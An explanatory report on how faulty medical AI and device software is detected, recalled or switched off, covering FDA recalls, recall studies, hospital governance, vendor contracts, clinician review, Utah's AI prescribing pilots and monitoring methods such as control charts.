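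The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. In Class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. Class III problems are unlikely to harm anyone. The class indicates how urgent the recall is, and the FDA often assigns it weeks after the manufacturer has started to act.

Nearly all recalls are voluntary. If a manufacturer won't act and serious harm or death is reasonably probable, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and clinicians to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the agency can turn this order into a compulsory recall. Chen and colleagues describe such cases as rare. The FDA can also take milder steps, such as writing directly to clinicians, as it did in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel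 Occlusion*, a letter about software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain.

Ordinary device law includes a power to stop a dangerous product, at least in principle, but hospitals receive the instruction only through the manufacturer.

### Following a recall

In February 2024 Tandem, the maker of the Control-IQ insulin controller, released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that displays data from its pump and gives the user limited control of the pump. The app kept crashing and restarting. Each restart increased Bluetooth communication, which drained the pump's battery, and the pump stops delivering insulin when its battery is empty.

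The dosing algorithm was sound, but a phone app emptied the pump's battery. A fallback dose would not have helped, because the pump needs power to deliver it. A law requiring a safe state for each foreseeable fault might have covered this fault, but only if the designers had foreseen that an app could empty the battery.

According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, Tandem stopped distributing version 2.7 of the app on 13 March and wrote to customers on 26 March, six weeks after the release. The letter told them to install version 2.7.1, keep the pump charged overnight and carry backup insulin delivery supplies. By 15 April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app, or about 380 copies for each reported injury. The FDA classified it as a Class I recall.

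The first repair did not fully work. In August Tandem warned that some users of version 2.7.1 still had batteries that drained too fast, and on 20 August it released version 2.8.2. In October Tandem told customers to delete that version and reinstall it, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024). FDA's record was still open in June 2026, more than two years after the recall began. An open record means some products still need correcting, though these may be phones whose owners never updated the app.

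The FDA's two accounts don't describe the complaint that started the recall, and they give different start dates, 5 March and 18 March. A recall by Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, shows the first step more clearly. Users of its Android app reported that the dose calculator ignored a decimal point if they typed it first. A pump could therefore be set to deliver 3 units of insulin instead of 0.3 (Fierce Biotech, 2024). Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) mentions two reports of adverse events. The company warned users in late November 2023 and released a corrected app about a week later, on 7 December.

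Some corrections are faster still. According to the FDA, Insulet told 11,016 phone users on 28 February 2023 that it was investigating a fault, and fixed it early the next day. This counts in favour of the present system, because no hospital could have repaired the software for all of those people overnight.

Neuroreader, software that measures the volume of brain structures on scans, is an example of a recall that was closed. RecallCheck's *Neuroreader Medical Image Processing Software*, a copy of the FDA's entry, reports that the company had distributed the software with a different reference database from the one the FDA had reviewed. A wrong reference database could make a normal brain look shrunken or a shrunken one look normal. The recall began in December 2020, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Neuroreader Medical Image Processing Software* (2021) records that the agency terminated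 it eight months later. Termination means that the agency is satisfied with the manufacturer's correction, but it does not certify that anyone has rechecked the patients whose scans the software had measured.

These cases suggest that device law works fairly well once someone has recognised a fault. The software companies warned users, sent out repairs and had to keep trying when a repair failed. But users or their doctors first had to notice that something was wrong, which is much easier with a dead battery or a tenfold dose than with a missing flag on an X-ray.

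### What the recall studies found

Critics of the present system are most likely to cite *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, and the paper puts that share at about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

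The 43% is a share of recall events. The researchers counted one event for each combination of device and recall number, so a few products with many recalls can dominate the total. Many AI devices are also recent, which raises the share of early recalls, since a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have a recall in its fifth year.

A fairer measure is the proportion of devices that had no recall, adjusted for how long each had been on the market. That was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Most new devices aren't recalled, but recalls do cluster early. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, then about 1.6% a year for the next two years and under 1% a year after that.

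Early recalls are less clear as evidence about the law. The researchers favour the reading that clearance without clinical testing lets faulty products through. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7) compared with the others, after adjustment for company type, specialty and clearance period. Supporters of existing law could reply that a recall in the first year means the manufacturer found the fault quickly, which can be true even of a device whose fault got through because it wasn't clinically tested.

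The researchers also found that public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect that investors push these companies to launch too soon. But public companies probably also sell more units and have larger departments for handling complaints, so more of their faults may be found. A manufacturer with no recalls may have a very safe product, or it may not be looking for faults.

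Ren and colleagues tested the link with clinical evidence differently and got a much less certain answer. They followed their 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024, and the median time to a recall was 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at a rate 39% higher than devices with published studies (a hazard ratio of 1.39). The plausible range for this ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be somewhat lower or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence was associated with a higher chance of recall. With only 43 recalled devices, their data can't support that conclusion on their own, though the result points the same way as the larger effect in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps*.

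Chen and colleagues compared the causes of recalls for 878 AI devices, 3,071 software-related devices and all 167,864 devices cleared under the 510(k) process, using records from 1997 to March 2024. Device design and software design together caused half of the AI recalls. Device design alone caused 8%, so software design must have caused most of that half. Software changes also caused a substantial share. Employee errors caused 2% of recalls across all devices and none among the AI devices.

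This gives some support to people who want to rely on existing law, because ISO 14971 already covers risk management during design. It also raises a difficulty for their view, since manufacturers were already supposed to be doing this when they made these products. The categories are also fairly broad, and "software design" could cover anything from a badly trained model to a crashing menu. Manufacturers mostly determine the causes themselves, and the FDA checks their reasoning.

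The FDA's public summaries make it hard for a hospital to judge a device before buying it. Of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, the summaries reported sensitivity for 166, a randomised trial for six and patient outcomes for three. Without a published sensitivity of 80%, the X-ray groups would not have known what counted as a fall in sensitivity. Reports after sale were also sparse. The agency had 489 adverse event reports, nearly all of malfunctions, and they concerned only 36 of the 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of those 36 (39%), compared with 4% of the devices without a report, which is consistent with complaints leading to recalls. But 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event report, so manufacturers evidently find some faults in other ways.

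### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the system's first three or so years on the market, without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments.

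Two patients who had strokes after surgery sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in the TruDi system contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection with the AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

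Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause. The FDA says the same about such reports in general, and it sometimes receives several about one incident. Neither the comparison nor Integra's statement includes the number of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, that alone could account for most of the increase. Still, a rise from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate.

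Device law did produce one partial shutdown. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers that one version of its TruDi navigation software showed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists a leak of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull among the possible results. The remedy was sensibly narrow. Customers were to stop using that curette with the system until they installed a new software version, but could keep using the system with other instruments. The FDA attributes the fault to a change in software design and does not mention AI or the injuries that Reuters described. The recall covered 141 units and was still open in June 2026.

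The argument that existing law is enough depends on the FDA having enough staff to enforce it, and Reuters also questioned whether it does. Between 2021 and October 2025, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports about products on its list of 1,357 AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Early in 2025, a unit of about 40 AI scientists lost about 15, and the office that wrote policy on AI devices lost around a third of its staff of 30. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

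### Harm that recall records leave out

A manufacturer can recall a device only after someone notices a fault. Philips ran a service that analysed heart recordings from patients wearing a sensor at home. From July 2022 to July 2024, one step of the analysis was switched off, so some abnormal heart rhythms never reached a technician for review, including some serious enough that the patient's doctor should have been told. The software is not described as AI, but its failure was hard to notice for the same reason as the X-ray tool's, because a missed problem and a healthy patient both produce no alert.

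Customers learned of the problem in late 2024. By then, or soon afterwards, the FDA had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to it, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*. Philips says it identified the issue itself and reported the correction in coordination with the agency. It also offered to reprocess affected patients' recordings, and each prescriber could request this for all, some or none of them, as described in FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). Many hospitals could not have done as much alone, but a patient whose doctor ignored the offer may never have had a second analysis.

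The Philips recall counts as one recall in the statistics. If Philips had not found the setting, there would have been no recall to count, however many patients had been hurt. The number of recalls therefore doesn't measure how many unsafe devices are in use. It could rise because devices got worse or because detection improved.

Diagnostic AI is particularly likely to cause harm that nobody reports. If a radiologist overlooks a cancer that the X-ray tool failed to flag, the hospital will probably treat it as a human error, or as one of the 20% of cancers the tool was expected to miss. No single case shows that the tool's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%. Reporting rules triggered by an identifiable incident therefore work poorly for this kind of fault, however short their deadlines are.

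The records also omit tools that the FDA doesn't review. Coleman and Pencina list sepsis models that a hospital builds for its own use, risk scores that come with electronic records, and software that transcribes consultations. They say it is unclear who is responsible for checking these. Sepsis alarms count as devices, so the law may cover some of these tools even though the FDA has never examined them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* also had to exclude software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, although some may have corrected dangerous faults.

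The records also don't show whether hospitals stopped using a product. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, it did not create a recall, because a hospital's decision to stop is not a manufacturer's correction. A recall that takes the form of an update, meanwhile, may not interrupt a hospital's use of the device at all. Recall counts mostly measure how often manufacturers decided to correct something, so they are useful for judging device law but provide little evidence of how often a shutdown protected patients.

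### Authorisations that expire

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* suggests that the FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied data confirming that the device works. This would remain within device law but change the current default, under which a cleared device stays on the market until someone finds a reason to remove it.

For the X-ray tool, the FDA might grant a three-year clearance and require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity in ordinary use. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the manufacturer would need about 250 confirmed cancers. A hospital group that sees five a week would take almost a year to collect them. Ten such groups could do it in five weeks, plus the time it takes to confirm the diagnoses. The study is therefore feasible for a popular tool that looks for a common disease. But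 a small company whose tool detects a rare disease might never find enough cases, and patients with that disease could lose a useful product.

The researchers do not estimate the costs, which could be considerable. Hospitals would have to match the tool's outputs to later diagnoses, and many would want payment for the work. If all 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list needed renewal every three years, the agency would have to review about 450 renewals a year, on top of new applications and with fewer specialists than before. If it rushed these reviews, renewal could become a formality.

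Expiry could also cause unsafe shutdowns. If the X-ray tool's manufacturer missed its deadline because of a slow study, hospitals would have to turn off a working tool, and the first group would lose four correct flags a week. Suddenly stopping an insulin controller would be much worse. A sensible expiry rule would end new sales first and give existing users time to arrange a fallback, unless the data showed that the device was dangerous.

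Certificates under the EU's device regulations already expire after at most five years. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would replace that limit with periodic reviews, partly to reduce the burden on manufacturers. A review could require the same evidence as a renewal, but the device would stay on the market while the manufacturer and the assessor argued about that evidence.

Even a strict expiry date would miss many faults. The X-ray tool could pass its renewal in May and lose sensitivity in June when engineers updated the scanners. Renewal would be better at catching devices that never worked as well as their manufacturers expected, and the early cluster of recalls suggests that some exist. The FDA could start with new devices that it clears without clinical testing. That would keep the number of renewals manageable and place the cost on the manufacturers that supplied the least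 evidence.

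## The view that hospitals and clinicians should hold the switch

Recalls and expiry dates apply to every copy of a product, but a fault may exist in only one hospital. Suppose 50 hospital groups of equal size use the X-ray tool and only one has installed the scanner update. The tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% in that group, but the average across all 50 falls only to 79.7%, a change the manufacturer would probably not notice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients.

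People who want hospitals to control shutdowns argue that whoever can see the local fault should decide. The hospital knows when its engineers update a scanner, when its patients change and how its staff respond to flags. It can also act quickly. The first X-ray group's staff hid the flags 45 minutes after the alarm, whereas a US manufacturer has 10 working days to report a correction it has already begun. For some tools nobody else is likely to act, because a device regulator may never have examined a transcription program or a model the hospital built for itself.

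Regulatory clearance is also a weak guide to whether a tool helps a particular hospital's patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital usually has to find out for itself whether a tool works for its patients.

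In practice, this view needs a law that makes manufacturers build in a stop function. The disagreement is about who decides when to use that function. The most serious doubt about hospitals is that they would be judging their own purchases. A department that spent two years getting a tool approved will be reluctant to announce that it misses cancers, and a hospital that has cut staff because of the tool may feel it can't manage without it.

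### What advisers ask of hospitals

Joyce and colleagues recommend splitting responsibility for a tool between two teams, which would reduce this conflict of interest. A deployment team, including someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software, proposes and runs the tool. A governance team oversees the deployment team and, if possible, shares no members with it. The hospital needs its own technology owner even for a tool it buys from a vendor, and some health systems appoint a member of their IT staff to the role.

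Before launch, the deployment team writes down which measurements it will watch, which values should trigger action, how staff will pause the tool and how they will work without it. The governance team can accept or change this plan. The hospital also names the person accountable for final safety decisions and reassigns the job when that person leaves. The reassignment is easy to neglect. If the only person who may suspend the X-ray tool changes jobs in March, the hospital may not notice until it needs to suspend the tool in June.

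*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of which version of a tool it is running, and reassess the tool after any change to its inputs or to the equipment that supplies them. Under that rule, the X-ray groups would have retested their tool after engineers updated the scanners.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, near misses and declining performance as patient safety events. This definition is useful for diagnostic tools because a hospital that follows it would investigate a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%, even if nobody could name a patient it had harmed.

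The American Hospital Association, a trade association for hospitals, told the US health department in its *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) that hospitals continually assess their AI models, but that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws harder to find. It suggested that the FDA consider requiring manufacturers to monitor their devices, with periodic retesting for low-risk tools and continuous surveillance for high-risk ones. It also opposed separate AI regulation outside existing health law. The association therefore agrees with parts of the case for relying on device law, and it doesn't ask for hospitals to be mainly responsible for finding faults.

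The association also objects to a proposed security rule that would make hospitals restore their systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack, because hospitals might have to bring systems back before they had finished assessing the threat. A law or contract that set a fixed date for turning a suspended AI tool back on would create the same danger.

### Duke Health's reporting system

Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to the form its staff use to report safety problems. When somebody ticks it, a clinician who specialises in AI events and a monitor from the AI governance team join the normal review. They look for the cause with the tool's clinical owner and its model owner. The reviewer records how serious the event was and how much harm it could have done, even if nobody was hurt. The two owners carry out the repair. Serious events go to the leaders of AI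 governance. Complaints that don't concern safety, such as those about an awkward screen, go into a separate register.

Duke also has a dashboard that counts problems by tool, place and severity. It adjusts the totals to make them comparable, since tools that are used more get more complaints. Ten reports about a tool that staff use 100,000 times a month may be less worrying than three about a tool they use 500 times. Counting by place could also reveal a fault that affects only one hospital in the network.

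This system takes staff very little effort, which is an advantage because busy nurses are unlikely to fill in a second form. But it works only if somebody notices that something went wrong and suspects the AI. If a patient turns out to have lung cancer eight months after a normal X-ray report, the doctor who files the safety report will tick the AI box only if they know that the hospital ran the image through an AI tool and the tool didn't flag it. Patients and families often notice harm first, but Joyce and colleagues point out that they rarely know a tool was in use.

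Some health systems partly address this problem by having governance staff review any safety report that might involve AI. A hospital could also have its software tick the box automatically whenever a tool has processed one of the patient's images or records. Duke's system is sensibly designed, but Joyce and colleagues, who describe it, do not report how many faults it has caught.

### What hospitals do in practice

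Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health and other health systems now design the kill switch for an AI tool before launching it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is what executives told a trade publication, not a test of whether the switches work.

Hospitals' checks on AI tools seem to be more developed before purchase than afterwards. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, vendors must answer a detailed questionnaire about a model's design, bias, retraining and tendency to invent text, according to *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Joyce and colleagues describe a similar process at Bryan Health, where five groups covering clinical care, IT security, law, quality and data each have a 12-question assessment, so a proposed tool may face 60 questions before anyone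 uses it. In March 2026 Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch, including how to monitor their value and return on investment.

Return on investment is reasonable to monitor, but it can conflict with safety. Hospitals retire tools because they cost too much or because the record system now has the same feature, and these retirements don't show that anyone was watching for harm. A cheap tool that has become less accurate without anyone noticing could pass a financial review every year.

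Turning off a tool also gets harder as staff come to depend on it. Umberto Tachinardi, the chief digital officer of UC Health in Cincinnati, contrasted hospitals with people at home, who can stop using a chatbot if they don't like it (Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*). A hospital may have rearranged appointments, staffing and training around its note-drafting tool, and some clinicians may be out of practice at working without it.

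### Contract terms

A hospital's contract can make the switch nearly useless, even if the hospital has a committee, a named decision-maker and a stop threshold. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals settle update policies, version control, auditing and responsibility for harm when they buy a tool. TechTarget reports that some companies, in healthcare and elsewhere, now ask vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts. Five contract terms matter most for a clinical tool.

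| Contract term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A way to turn the tool off without the vendor's help | The duty radiologist waits for a help desk that opens at 9 a.m. |
| Notice before each update, with its likely effects on safety | Staff can't test the new version first, or connect a change in output to it |
| Access to logs | Staff can't date the start of the fault or list the patients |
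| The right to suspend without penalty | The hospital loses money by stopping, so it waits |
| Help with a look-back | Staff have the old images but no corrected model to run them through |

The penalty may be the most harmful omission because it affects the decision to suspend the tool. Suppose the first X-ray group pays $2 an image and has promised to buy at least 100,000 analyses a year. It normally uses about 104,000. If it suspends the tool for 13 weeks, it will use only 78,000 and owe $44,000 for the 22,000 it didn't use. That isn't a huge sum for a hospital group, but it is enough to make a manager delay the suspension to collect another week of data.

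Vendors also have a fair concern that a hospital that has tired of a tool could invent a safety problem to avoid paying for it. The contract can address this by letting the hospital suspend the tool at once if it records a genuine safety concern, and leaving any dispute about money until later. An outside expert could settle disputes.

Look-backs raise a similar question of cost. When the second X-ray group reruns its 14,000 old films through the corrected tool, the vendor might treat them as new analyses and charge $28,000. The vendor should pay if it was at fault, but here it could argue that the hospital changed the scanners without telling it. A good contract would require the vendor to do the work first and let the two sides divide the bill afterwards, so that patients don't have to wait for the dispute to end.

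Even an excellent contract with the AI vendor would not have ensured that the X-ray groups got notice of this change, because a different company made the scanners. The hospital also needs a promise of notice from the suppliers of any equipment or software that sends data to the tool.

### The clinician as the failsafe

Some people make the narrower claim that decision support already has a failsafe because a clinician judges every output. This idea is attractive because the clinician is already there and can act on the first patient, without waiting weeks for statistics. If a drafted note lists a drug that the patient has never taken, the doctor who has just seen the patient may well notice and delete it.

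US law relies on this idea when it exempts some decision support from device regulation. One of the four tests for exemption is whether the developer intends health professionals to be able to check the basis for the recommendations independently. The current FDA guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from earlier that month.

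The FDA recommends that decision-support software describe in plain language its purpose, the information it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and whose data they used. It should also show the patient facts it used and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The FDA does not accept that a professional can review the software properly when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. For example, the FDA may not enforce its rules against a tool that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart problems, but a tool that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours is a regulated device.

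The boundary between these cases is unclear. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "time-critical." A prediction for the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and one for the 90 days after a lung transplant does not, but a developer whose tool predicts a week ahead has to guess whether the term applies.

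A bigger problem is that the exemption depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the tool's recommendations, not on whether they do. The FDA says only that developers may need to test this with users "in some cases". Some outputs are also hard to check even with a full explanation. A surgeon can see that a transplant model has the wrong age for a patient, but can't tell from a description of its training data that a stated risk of 14% should have been 22%. The law relies most on clinicians when a tool is exempt, yet if their review fails, the developer has none of a device manufacturer's duties to report the harm or correct the product.

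### How well clinicians catch faults

The QRISK2 error tested clinician review under unusually favourable conditions. A ten-year risk score is not urgent, and the wrong information was the patient's own medical history, which the GP was well placed to know. Individual GPs may have corrected many scores without telling anyone, but their reviews did not stop errors that went back up to seven years.

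*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a clinician's nominal involvement is not an adequate check if that person can't reliably detect errors, lacks the time to question the output or receives too many outputs. Time is often the difficulty. Suppose a doctor uses a tool to draft 20 notes a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly. The checking takes an hour, which may be more time than the tool saves, so the doctor will be tempted to skim.

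*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, concludes that clinicians can't practically review every message and that trying to can cause errors through fatigue. Even at one minute per conversation, reading them all would take one clinician nearly three years of full-time work. The paper also warns that occasional, unplanned checks will probably miss important failures. It recommends planning which conversations humans review and using the findings to change how the system behaves.

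Clinician review reduces the harm from a faulty tool. Suppose radiologists confirm every cancer that the X-ray tool flags and find 70% of the ones it doesn't. The tool normally leaves 20 out of 100 cancers unflagged, and the radiologists miss 6 of those. After the scanner update, it leaves 35 unflagged and they miss an average of 10.5. If automation bias means they find only half of the unflagged cancers, the misses rise from 10 to 17.5. In both cases, the fault increases the number of missed cancers by 75%. Radiologists who find more of the unflagged cancers lower the total, but they can't cancel the effect of the fault because they don't know it is there.

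Clinicians would be a better safeguard if hospitals collected reports of the errors they notice. A doctor who deletes an invented drug from a note protects one patient, but a hospital that learned of 30 such deletions in a week would know to suspend the tool. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

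Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live is too strong, since a hospital may have oversight that its researchers didn't describe, and 12 published studies can't represent every hospital. Still, the finding fits with Bryan Health's unfinished plans. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also finds few real examples of governance after launch. It describes one in which staff oversee an AI agent inside a record system by combining live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring and controlled experiments. So this kind of oversight is possible, at least for an institution with enough expertise.

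The same paper cites a trial of note-drafting software that covered 8,527 patient visits. The researchers measured how long clinicians spent on notes and how burnt out they felt, but not whether the notes were accurate. Clinicians can be happy with a tool whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

If the law treats the clinician as the failsafe, the clinician may also unfairly get the blame for a fault that only the vendor or the hospital could have found. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, argues in a 2026 brief that developers and healthcare organisations must be accountable for their own parts as well.

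### Reducing review in stages in Utah

Review by a doctor can also be a temporary safeguard that a company removes as evidence builds up. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

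From the 101st patient on, the tool moves from supporting decisions to making them, and the physician can only discover a bad prescription afterwards. How safe this is depends partly on what the first 100 patients can show. If the physician finds no dangerous errors among them, the true rate of dangerous errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no dangerous errors, it could be as high as 0.6%.

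Reviewing weekly samples is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them are wrong and the physician checks 20. The chance that the sample includes at least one mistake is about 19%, so on average it would take roughly five weeks to find the first one, and by then about ten patients would have had the wrong treatment. This delay seems acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can kill someone within days.

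Utah started more cautiously with a riskier group of drugs. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot in which AI handles prescription renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes of treatment.

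In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of every 100 requests, then, physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals that the AI would have allowed. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. About three months into the pilot, the state's AI office said that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the sample is small, and these judgements come from the company and its own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

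The pilot also led to a dispute about who may stop such a system. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes a letter of 20 April 2026 in which Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued, so giving clinicians a formal role in oversight is not the same as giving them the power to stop a system.

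Staged review is a good idea if it can also return to an earlier stage. If a company updates its model after the 500th patient, the evidence from those patients is about the old version. Full review should restart after any change that could affect prescribing, or when a weekly sample reveals a serious mistake.

### Hospitals without the staff

The strongest practical objection is that many hospitals can't do all this. Joyce and colleagues' plan needs two teams, several named owners, regular monitoring and people who can interpret the results. A small rural hospital may have one person in IT and no data scientist. The American Hospital Association says that inadequate payment has left many hospitals unable to invest in AI infrastructure. It says that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covered only 83 cents of each dollar hospitals spent in 2023. The association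 has an interest in higher payments, but Joyce and colleagues also warn of an "AI divide" between well-resourced hospitals and the rest.

One reply is that having the switch takes far fewer resources than running a monitoring programme. Even a small hospital can write a page of instructions, practise the fallback once a year and name one clinician on each shift who may suspend a tool. It can also focus its effort where the danger is greatest. Joyce and colleagues accept that low-risk tools may need only user feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, and an occasional review. WakeMed, a regional system in North Carolina, starts with small pilots among interested clinicians, which limits the number of patients at risk while staff learn how a tool behaves.

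Monitoring is harder for a hospital to do alone. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a week would normally see ten flags. The faulty tool would produce seven or eight, which nobody could tell apart from a quiet week. Hospitals can overcome this by pooling their data. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools, and it uses them to report back to each organisation and look for wider trends. For a small hospital, joining such a registry is probably more useful than setting up another committee.

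Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to provide technical support for poorer hospitals. They suggest rewarding good risk management through Medicare's quality measures and legally protecting hospitals that share information about AI safety problems, since a hospital's lawyers may otherwise advise it to keep quiet. These proposals would help, but they depend on funding and legislation that aren't yet in place.

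A stricter answer is that a hospital shouldn't use a tool it can't oversee. That is right for tools that control treatment, but for decision support it could do more harm than good, because a hospital with no specialist on site at night may gain more from a second opinion on its X-rays than a teaching hospital does. Such a hospital could use the tool provided someone else monitors it. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, as the American Hospital Association suggests, but it would have to check each hospital's results separately, because an average over 50 hospital groups could still look fine when the tool was failing at one hospital.

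## Whether unsafe performance can be detected in time

No matter who has the authority to shut a tool down, someone first has to notice that it has become unsafe. A fall in accuracy is rarely obvious, so hospitals have to look for evidence in several places.

| Signal | How quickly it arrives | In the X-ray example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | The same day | Image files carry a new scanner software version | Whether the change affects accuracy |
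| Changed outputs | Days to weeks | The share of X-rays flagged falls from 10% to 7.5% | Faults that replace right flags with wrong ones |
| User complaints | Hours to months | A radiologist says the tool keeps missing obvious growths | Anything users can't see |
| Safety reports | Weeks to years | A doctor reports a late diagnosis | Harm that nobody connects with the tool |
| Confirmed outcomes | Weeks to months | The tool had flagged only 65% of the cancers that doctors later confirmed | Cancers that nobody has diagnosed yet |

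Most quick signals of unsafe performance are indirect, and monitoring outcomes directly is slow. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that indirect monitoring may miss drift that matters to patients, while monitoring outcomes requires confirmed results that a hospital may not have.

Even so, simple counts of how often algorithms run can reveal many problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose radiologists use 17 imaging algorithms built in-house. Two of them stopped running, and nobody complained. In one case, staff had changed the description that scanners attach to a set of images, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, an IT change had broken the routing. Monitoring staff noticed both problems because they get a weekly email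 listing how often each algorithm has run.

Mayo's software also alerts staff when an unfamiliar scanner model appears in the data. A similar alert for new scanner software versions would have prompted the X-ray groups to test their tool in the first week after the update.

Unlike most hospitals, Mayo wrote the algorithms it uses and can inspect every step. Even so, it began monitoring in earnest only in 2024, more than four years after the first algorithm went into use. It still depends on people to notice output that is wrong rather than missing.

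### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that show how much it normally varies. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains that the method comes from manufacturing. The chart helps separate ordinary variation from "special-cause" variation, which has a cause worth looking for.

The first X-ray group takes 2,000 chest X-rays a week, and its tool normally flags 200. Chance alone would give the weekly count a standard deviation of about 13. Charts often set their limits three standard deviations from the normal count, which here means 160 and 240. A working tool's count would fall below 160 less than once in ten years. The faulty tool flags about 150, so the chart has roughly a 79% chance of catching it in the first week.

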